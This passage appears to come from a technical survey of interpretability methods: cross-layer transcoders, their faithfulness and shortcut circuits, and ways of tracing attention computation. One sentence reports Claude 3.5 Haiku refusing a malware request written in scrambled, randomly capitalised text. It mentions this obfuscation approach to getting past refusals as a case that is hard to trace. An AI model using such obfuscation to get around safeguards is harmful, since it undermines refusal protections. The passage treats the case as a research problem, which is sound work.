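| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

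The completeness scores are almost the same, so a typical step in this CLT graph is hardly more likely to be free of error than one in the per-layer graph. The replacement scores can differ much more because every step in a path must be free of error. If each step had a 0.8 chance of being free of error, a two-step path would have a 0.64 chance and a four-step path a 0.41 chance. Shorter paths could therefore account for much of the CLT's higher replacement score. Across a larger set of prompts, switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs also gave the largest average improvement in these scores.

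This is a real improvement only if the original model doesn't take the steps that the CLT leaves out. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly activating each other, and the CLT graph does not. If these features also activate each other in the original model, the shorter CLT graph is easier to read but less faithful.

Some prompts are much harder to trace. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled text with random capital letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. Unusual prompts like this may be the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

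### How quickly the errors grow

Ameisen and colleagues measured mechanistic faithfulness by making the same change in the 18-layer model and its local replacement model, such as altering one feature at one position, and comparing the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The squared difference between them was about 0.4 times the squared size of the effect, as expected for two vectors of equal length at that angle.

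The discrepancies compound over later layers. The directions drift apart gradually, but the sizes can diverge to a degree the researchers call catastrophic. Larger CLTs were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. The researchers suspect that much of the difference in size comes from normalisation. When a change makes the residual stream longer, the original model scales it back, while the local replacement model keeps using the recorded scaling factor. The researchers froze attention patterns in both models, so the test doesn't measure disagreement that changes in attention would cause.

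Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities as the CLT in this test, and their errors accumulated only slightly faster. The CLT's advantage is therefore large in replacement score but small in this test, which compares it with the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the graphs predict a change's effects a few layers later reasonably well and its effects many layers later much less well. On 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features, keeping the direct change within about two layers. The rank correlation between the measured effects and the influence in the graph was 0.72.

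*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern for full replacement in an image model. The model's accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position. CLTs and per-layer transcoders performed about equally well. The drop may be partly because this model's early layers are hard to replace, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

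### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, and combining many graphs is hard because different prompts activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature, but found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features also became more specific as the CLT got larger.

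The CLT contains connections that don't depend on the prompt. The global weight from feature s to feature t is the overlap between t's encoder and the sum of the vectors that s writes in the layers before t. In principle, a table of these weights would describe the replacement model on all inputs.

In practice, most of the table is hard to read because of interference, the accidental connections that Turner and colleagues also found in their one-layer model. Many of the largest weights of a feature for naming a game linked it to features with no clear connection to games. Even among the largest one-millionth of the weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so those weights have no effect on ordinary text despite their size.

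Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by multiplying each weight by the average activation of s when t is active, with cases where t is strongly active counting more towards the average. This brought many sensible connections to the top of the list for the game feature. But some connections with tiny weights also ranked near the top, so the result depends heavily on which features occur together and much less on the weights. The filter also hides inhibition, because if one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together and the filter removes their connection.

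Global weights also leave out all the information that attention heads move between positions. Including it would require a weight for each head and each chain of heads, and an explanation of when those heads attend to which positions.

Addition was an exception. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. This removed most of the interference, because the features they kept all take part in the same task. They could also describe each feature completely on this task by plotting its activation for every sum on a 100-by-100 grid. Most of the remaining connections then made sense.

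For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the answer at around 92. Another group computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Later features combine the two to get 95. The intermediate "6 plus 9" features are necessary because a feature applies its threshold to a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. A feature active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the contributions for each pair of sums add up to the same total. It therefore couldn't mean "the sum is 5". The model needs features for particular pairs of digits, which it can then combine.

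Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" changed Haiku's answer to 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, but adding 6 to itself would have given 92, so this explanation isn't exact. Before they had the grids, the researchers also misread some features. Based on examples in ordinary text, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. No such grid exists for a topic like refusal, so similar mistakes there can't be corrected this way.

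### Cheaper training and better scores

Since 2025, CLTs have become somewhat more accurate and now take less compute to train, but the newer results don't show that CLTs follow the original model's steps any better.

CLTs are hard to scale to deep models because they need a set of decoders for every pair of an earlier and a later layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside* in which the number of parameters is proportional to L² + 3L for L layers. By this formula, a CLT for a 36-layer model has about 3.7 times as many parameters as one for an 18-layer model with the same width and number of features per layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with five million features for a model with nine billion parameters would take 3,844 hours on one H100 chip.

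At first few people outside Anthropic could train CLTs. In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, published joint replications and extensions. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced this work along with open CLTs and training code. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a library that covers every step from training to attribution graphs. Draye, Palit and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. The library divides the features among the chips and compresses the stored activations, which shrank from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

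Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are higher than the scores in Anthropic's example, but they come from different models and prompts, so they don't show that the method has improved. Training directly on the replacement score gave unstable, noisy results, so Draye and colleagues still minimise reconstruction error and hope that this also raises the replacement score.

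*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) made a fairer comparison by applying several training methods to the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Its own method drops the sparsity penalty. For each token, the method ranks the features of all 36 layers together and keeps the top 360, so it can use more features in layers that are harder to reconstruct. It gave about 14 features to each of the hardest middle layers and fewer than one, on average, to the last layer.

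| | JumpReLU | Same number of features in each layer | Cross-Layer TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 452 | 360 | 360 |
| Variance left unexplained | 32.17% | 27.64% | 27.07% |
| Replacement score | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.617 |
| Completeness score | 0.897 | 0.894 | 0.902 |

Because the number of active features is fixed, the software can skip the inactive ones, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast. The gain in accuracy is more modest. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%. If this trend continued beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

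### Agreement and faithfulness since 2025

Neither Draye and colleagues nor Zhuo and colleagues report how often a full replacement model picks the same next token as the original. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a CLT for GPT-2 Small reached 59% on this measure with an L0 of 79. The model has only 12 layers, and Goodfire considers the result consistent with Anthropic's. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still cited 50% as the main figure and listed how fidelity changes in large models as an open question. Some reported figures are much higher, such as 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). But that study used prompts from its own tasks, while Anthropic deliberately excluded easy tokens.

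Goodfire also compared its CLT with the known circuit for completing sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. In the earlier account, neurons raise the scores of years later than the one in the prompt. Goodfire found features that respond to later dates and larger numbers in ordinary text. But one of the most influential features raised the same large numbers whatever the year in the prompt, so it would promote 62 even when that year ended in 90. Several features together might still make the right comparison, in which case the CLT divides the computation differently from the neurons.

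Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested faithfulness more directly by comparing the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. If a transcoder works like its MLP, the two tables should be similar. For a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely match a single neuron of the original MLP, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. The 0.3 isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.8, which came from a different model and compared changes between layers. A Jacobian also includes changes in directions that may never occur with ordinary text.

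They also found that the features that don't match neurons vary more between training runs. In one comparison, two transcoders with a million features each shared only about 22,000. If most features depend on the random numbers at the start of training, they are unlikely to be the units that the model's later layers use.

They also kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and trained a single linear map to correct the output. This reconstructed the MLPs' outputs worse than transcoders did, but the resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's. The lower reconstruction error that Draye and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues train for may therefore come from matching details that have little effect on what the model does.

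Most of this evidence concerns per-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't match the original model's computation. But a feature could describe something real that is spread over neurons in several layers, which a comparison with single neurons would miss. Methods that decompose the model's own weights partly avoid the risk of a mismatch because they don't train a separate network to imitate the model.

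## A toy network whose intermediate step the transcoder skips

Nobody knows the true steps a language model takes, so it is hard to check whether a CLT's shorter paths leave any of them out. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) therefore tested CLTs on a tiny network whose steps they chose themselves. They did the work in a one-week research sprint and posted it on the forum LessWrong as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

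### Two steps to one answer

The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false), and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

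i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Neuron e outputs 1 if a is true and b is false, and f covers the reverse case. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The sum e + f + g + h is therefore the number of XORs that are true, and i is 1 only if that number is 2. Two of the 16 possible inputs give:

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

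In the second row c equals d, so the sum is only 1 and i is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition. Neuron i reads only what the first layer writes. Cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the network, which confirms that it needs both steps.

### A lookup table in the first layer

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features.

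Eight first-layer features produced the transcoder's entire output. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true. Each of these wrote the correct values for e to h and, through its second decoder, for i. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled what the first four would otherwise have written. On average, two features were active per input.

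A simplified version shows why one step is enough. The neuron ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) outputs 1 for the input in the first row of the table and 0 for the other 15. Summing the outputs of four such neurons, one for each case where i is true, gives the correct i without computing e to h first.

Someone reading the CLT would conclude that the inputs determine e through h and, separately, i. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the two steps. The second transcoder could have read a through d directly, since they are still in the residual stream, but it gave weight only to e, f, g and h.

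### Why the shortcut is cheap

A CLT's training does not reward it for keeping intermediate steps. A second-layer feature would count as another active feature, which training penalizes much more than giving an existing first-layer feature another decoder vector.

TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, does not penalize extra decoder vectors. In Cross-Layer TopK, they even help a feature get selected, because Zhuo and colleagues rank each feature by its activation multiplied by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors.

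The usual JumpReLU penalty increases only slowly with extra decoder vectors. It also uses the joined length, which is only √N for N vectors of length 1, and the tanh in the penalty flattens the increase further. If a feature's activation and the constant c are both 1, the penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76 for writing to one layer and tanh(√12), or just under 1, for writing to twelve. Twelve separate features that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of 9.1.

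A shallow substitute for a deep computation usually needs many more features, but these add little to the penalty because it applies only to features that are active on the current input, and only a few entries of a lookup table apply at once. The size of the table does limit this shortcut. Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, while 40 have about a trillion, far more than any CLT has features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT may therefore have to keep some of the intermediate steps in computations with many inputs.

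### When merging layers is right

Merging layers is sometimes correct, since CLTs exist to handle features that several layers build up together. Suppose layers 4 and 5 each add part of a "plural subject" feature, and layer 5 doesn't need layer 4's part to produce its own. A single CLT feature describes this well. If layer 5 instead reads "plural subject" and writes "plural verb next", the model has taken two steps, and the CLT should have two features.

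Lange and colleagues suggest checking whether the two layers write in different directions, as they do in the toy network. A stronger test is to cut the connection between the layers. The behaviour should persist if both layers only add to the same feature, but break if the later layer transforms what the earlier one wrote.

Amplification is harder to classify. In the Copenhagen example, cutting the connection would weaken the feature even if later layers only amplify it. Lange and colleagues point out that a feature persisting for ten layers can look exactly like a shortcut past nine of them. They suspect that current CLTs can't merge persistent features across layers without also hiding shortcuts.

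### Signs of the same problem in language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, their early layers should have a disproportionate number of active features. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, even though they were also trained jointly on the sum of all layers' losses. The imbalance therefore comes from the cross-layer decoders, not from GPT-2 Small's activations.

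They also traced predictions in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using an existing CLT and existing per-layer transcoders. With the CLT, nearly all the positive contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers. With the per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed about equally. The study's text describes 60 prompts, split equally between memorised passages, purpose-written prompts and sentences from the internet, but the results chart's caption gives 45, and the study doesn't explain the difference. This comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2 Small because different people trained the CLT and the per-layer transcoders.

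Neither result distinguishes shortcuts from legitimate merging. A CLT that correctly merges a repeated feature also moves it to the earliest layer where it occurs, and this alone would make the early layers look more active.

The pattern also varies between models. In the CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues, the middle layers had the most active features with both JumpReLU and their own method. But their method also had 13.8 active features in layer 3, almost as many as at the peak, though layer 3 is much easier to reconstruct. They attribute this to the small penalty for writing to later layers, as Lange and colleagues would predict.

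Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some CLT features are unlike any neuron. These features generally have more than 80% of their decoders' squared length in later layers, compared with about half for a distinct group of neuron-like features in late layers. This difference is consistent with both shortcuts and legitimate merging.

### A software licence

The MIT licence, which accompanies much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised the licence and predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty. Lange and colleagues compared how the two kinds of transcoder explain this prediction.

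In the explanation from the per-layer transcoders, much of the prediction of "sell" comes from general grammar. One group of late features raises the scores of "sell", "selling", "sold" and "sale". Another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and raises the scores of more such verbs. Both groups therefore raise the score of "sell", and a few connections specific to the licence seem to add the memorised part.

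The CLT also had a feature for "sell" words, but none that matched the verb-list features. Its late features connected mostly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are always active, which makes it look as if the model simply memorised the text.

The verb-list features are not specific to the licence. They responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and to none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers set these features to moderately negative values, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In a made-up licence, the same change shifted predictions from present-tense verbs to forms like "publishing" and "printing".

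So the model can use these directions, and the CLT's account leaves them out, but this doesn't prove that the model normally relies on them to complete the MIT licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Cutting the connection between layers would test this more directly, but that is much harder in Gemma, where features don't have their own dimensions.

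One reader objected that the case shows only that a CLT missed one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that this was the point, since the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic, and said the team was working on more cases. The toy network and the penalty give a reason to expect more omissions, but they don't show how common omissions are in a language model, and a single licence example can't either.

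### Per-layer transcoders can memorise too

Per-layer transcoders kept both steps of the toy network, but they can misrepresent a single step. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that asks readers to treat its results as preliminary, demonstrates this with a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random inputs, a transcoder easily finds these two ReLUs for each input. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. With p making up only 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that detects p and writes p:

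p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original network treats p like any other input. The transcoder memorised p because the correct method needs three active features for it, while the new feature handles it alone. How much a transcoder memorises depends on the product of how often the input is repeated and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature reproduces p exactly, since ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. But if the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 in the first three places, while the feature outputs 0.9 in all three. The Jacobians also differ at p itself, because each output of the original network depends only on the corresponding input, while each of the transcoder's three outputs depends on all three inputs.

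Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. Comparing full Jacobians would take a great deal of computation, so the method compares how the two layers respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same result on average. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left the ordinary features for those three inputs slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder might lower the penalty without matching the original computation, by adding features with large weights that are barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable, because superposition affects the original network's Jacobian too.

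Olah thinks the risk is limited for per-layer transcoders because they must reproduce the real network's state after every MLP. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that must have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) must also reproduce every MLP's output, but it can compute a later output directly from an earlier layer's input, without using the outputs in between. In the toy network, the CLT matched the outputs of both layers but skipped the intermediate step.

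### Whether faithfulness means more than prediction

Some readers of the study questioned whether a skipped step matters. One pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole XOR formula, so a one-layer account might be good enough. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and that model used two steps.

Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they make wrong predictions on inputs unlike the training data, and asked for an example using inputs other than 1 and −1. The simplified lookup table provides one. It matches the original network on all 16 training inputs, but for the input (2, −1, 1, 1), the original network has e = 2 and therefore i = 1, while all four lookup neurons output 0. The trained CLT might behave differently from the lookup table, and Lange and colleagues did not test it on such inputs.

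Lange liked the idea and thought it might relate to the team's unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest for a lookup table. But Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions on new inputs. For example, two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

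The reader accepted this definition but still cared only about the predictions. That seems reasonable for someone who only needs to know what a model will output, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to change the model or check its reasoning. If we set e to 0 for the input (1, −1, −1, 1), the real network's answer changes from true to false, while the CLT's account implies that i stays at 1. Someone checking whether a model carries out the calculation it writes down needs to know which steps it takes, even if the answer is always right.

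### Remedies

Lange and colleagues had not systematically tested any remedies. They thought the most promising was to penalise the sum of the decoder vectors' lengths instead of the length of the vectors joined together, so that writing to twelve layers counts twelve times as much as writing to one. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how L0 varied between layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. One possible reason is that if the sum goes inside the tanh, the penalty on a feature can't exceed 1 however many layers it writes to, so one feature is still penalised much less than twelve.

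They also suggest letting each feature write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of decoder sets from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit would also prevent long shortcuts, but a CLT could still skip steps within each group of layers.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, address the problem of new inputs with a training method that limits a substitute's worst error over a region of activations around a sentence. The method lowered the proven upper bound on the error of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%. But they could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words in the sentence, perhaps partly because such changes also affect GPT-2 itself. They leave CLTs to future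 work. Such a guarantee would cover a CLT's outputs but not its steps, so a shortcut that was accurate throughout the region would still satisfy it.

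## Tracing why attention looks where it does

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given. It shows that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended from the second token to the first. It also doesn't show which head was responsible, because each edge adds up all the routes between two features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts, since choosing where to attend is often the most important step.

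### What frozen patterns hide

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this completion has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the output "Sally". Haiku evidently copied the name from there, as most readers would have guessed, but the graph doesn't show how it found the right token to copy.

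The omission matters more in a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B", and the graph has an edge from the "B" features at that option's label to the output "B". That edge could look the same whether Haiku identified 1945 as the correct date or always picked the middle option.

The researchers also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong input from the token "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain why the answers differed. But the input came through different heads. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it clashes. The comparison happens in the attention patterns, so a graph that freezes them leaves it out. When the researchers swapped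 a "yellow" feature for a "red" one only where these heads compute their queries, Haiku's answer changed from yes to no.

### How many pairs there are

A head's score for attending from position i to position j is the product of a query, which it computes from the residual stream xᵢ, and a key, which it computes from xⱼ:

score = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has rewritten each x as a sum of active features, each with an activation a and a direction v, plus an error. Multiplying out the score gives one term for every feature m at position i and every feature n at position j,

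aₘ aₙ (W_Q vₘ) · (W_K vₙ)

along with some terms for constants and errors. With F active features on each side, there are F² pairs for each head and each pair of positions, so 100 features a side give 10,000. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself and with every earlier token. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, that makes about 300 million terms.

This is still far better than expanding everything back to the tokens, which gave 13²² terms for a single head in the last layer of a twelve-layer attention-only model. Anyone who understands the features can stop expanding after one layer.

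Calculating only each feature's total contribution also shortens the list, from 10,000 numbers to 200. But the totals don't show which features work together. When a prompt mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku answers "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features in the query match "token after Mary" features in the key. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Suppose the first match contributes 3 to the score, the second contributes 2, and the mixed pairs contribute nothing. The totals are then 3 and 2 on each side. They would be the same if the two matches contributed 1.8 and 0.8 and each mixed pair contributed 1.2, but then removing the aunt feature from the key would also weaken the effect of "Mary" in the query.

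A complete explanation of one score doesn't explain the attention pattern, because after softmax, a position's share of the attention also depends on every other position's score. A position that scores 2 gets about 67% of the attention if two other positions score 1 and 0, but only about 6% if they both score 4. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions to the score at every position, including the negative ones, but they don't yet have an automatic way to find which contributions kept a head from attending elsewhere.

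### One computation in several heads

These calculations treat each head as a unit, but heads may be no better than neurons as units of analysis. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model spreads one attention operation over several heads and uses one head for several operations. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a toy model in which training packed five such operations into two heads.

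In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer language model. These transcoders imitate an attention layer with features that heads carry from one position to another, and each feature could use its own mixture of the layer's heads. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

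The spreading seems to extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the values that heads compute in layers 4 and 10. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. A method that explains each attention layer by itself may therefore split up operations that the model performs across layers.

### Attribution with the original heads

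Kamath and colleagues keep the original heads and try to explain their scores. They first need to know which heads carried an edge. This brings back the problem of counting paths, even with cross-layer transcoders, because chains of heads can connect features that are several layers apart. The researchers therefore place features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. The contribution of head h to an edge from feature s to feature t is then

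aₛ aₜ (vₜ · O_h V_h vₛ) × A_h

Here V_h and O_h are the matrices the head uses to read and write, and A_h is how strongly it attends from t's position to s's position. The scores that need explaining are those of the heads with the largest contributions.

They tried three ways of placing the features. Two rebuild the output of each attention layer, one with multi-token transcoders and the other with sparse autoencoders. In both cases, errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. They give no figures, but this is fairly direct evidence that adding substitutes for attention makes the compounding worse. This is probably because the residual stream after ten layers is the sum of about twenty attention and MLP outputs, so if each comes from a substitute, the sum contains about twenty errors.

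They chose the third option, training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer to approximate the sum directly. Unlike with transcoders, the steps through MLPs are then not linear, so the edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt in question.

For "Aunt Sally", this revealed a version of the induction mechanism that works with concepts as well as tokens. Some heads attend from first names to a title just before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" without changing what the heads copied. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

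They had to make this change in 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads probably compensate when some stop attending. They also ignored the effect of position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features in the keys at option B. They seem always to favour correct answers, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features at B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported the mechanism. The graph now explains how Haiku turns a judgement about the options into a letter, but the researchers couldn't fully explain how Haiku recognises that 1945 is correct. Some of the input comes from features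 for the end of World War II, and error nodes hide most of what arrives from other tokens.

### Substitutes for whole attention layers

Jermyn and colleagues had also tried replacing attention more completely. Their "attention replacement layer" had many more heads than the original. They trained it to reproduce the original layer's output while penalising heads with complicated QK and OV parts. Some of the new heads performed induction or handled one specific combination of tokens, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers ran into training problems they could not solve, though they thought the approach could probably work.

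They then tried to reproduce only the attention patterns, using features that each match one direction in the query with one direction in the key. They struggled to get the error below about 25% with far fewer active features than a head has dimensions. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they added.

He and colleagues had more success with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which is similar in design to the replacement layer. A Lorsa head reads one number from each position and writes in one direction. For example, suppose it gives 90% of its attention to a token where it reads 4, and 10% to a token where it reads 1. Its activation is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and it adds 3.7 times its output direction to the residual stream. At each token, only the heads with the largest activations contribute. He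 and colleagues trained Lorsa to minimise the squared difference from the original layer's output in every layer of two open models:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK parts per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Weights per attention layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
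| Weights per attention layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

About a quarter of the units they found were spread over several original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" when a phrase containing that word repeats, drew almost equally on two heads in Pythia's layer 5. They also used automated scoring to test how well short descriptions fit the Lorsa heads and the features of sparse autoencoders. In 24 comparisons across layers, the descriptions fit the Lorsa heads better in six and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

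Arithmetic heads in Llama show how several simple units can replace one complicated one. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way.

Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than where it attends. The 6,000 Lorsa heads in a layer of Pythia share 96 QK parts, each as wide as an original head's. In experiments by He and colleagues, narrower QK parts reduced accuracy considerably. This fits the difficulty Jermyn and colleagues had with one-direction features, and suggests that a head matches queries and keys along many directions at once. Explaining a Lorsa head's attention therefore still requires examining pairs of features.

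### Replacing attention and MLPs together

With substitutes for both attention and MLPs, one can build a replacement model in which every main component is interpretable. The ICLR 2026 version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports an early attempt on a toy transformer, which revealed clean circuits covering the whole model. The Lorsa team had not yet done the same for larger models but hoped to.

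The team, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, followed this in February 2026 with complete replacement models, which combine Lorsa with transcoders. The news list for OpenMOSS's software library *Llamascopium* lists *Bridging the Attention Gap: Complete Replacement Models for Complete Circuit Tracing* as the primary paper. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on the website Neuronpedia.

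In these graphs, active Lorsa heads are nodes alongside the transcoder features. Selecting a head shows which tokens it read from and which query and key features contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs, so a user can trace why the head attended where it did. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents this as a tool and doesn't report how closely the model agrees with Qwen, how large the graphs are or how errors grow.

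Ordinary attribution graphs treat the attention between features as exact. Replacing attention with substitutes adds steps to each path, and an error at any step lowers the replacement score. A complete replacement model could therefore score lower than one with frozen attention and still explain more of the computation, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

### Training attention to be sparse

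*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of training a substitute. The method adds a gate to every link between two positions in an attention head. The query and the key determine the probability that the gate is open. A closed gate removes the link completely, whereas softmax always leaves at least a small weight. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss near a target. If the loss rises above the target, the pressure towards sparsity automatically eases.

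| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |

A head reading 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links to the same or earlier positions, so keeping 0.22% of them would leave fewer than five on average. The losses rose slightly, and OLMo kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. Draye and colleagues leave open how well this works in larger models or on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

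The training made the circuits for single tasks smaller. When GPT-2 continued a repeated string of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter before the training and nine afterwards. Across the tasks, the number of heads fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 and the number of links by a factor of 5.4 to 97. But when the researchers ranked heads by their average importance over a whole task, the sparse model needed more heads than the original to complete dates with a later year. They suspect it uses different circuits for different sentences.

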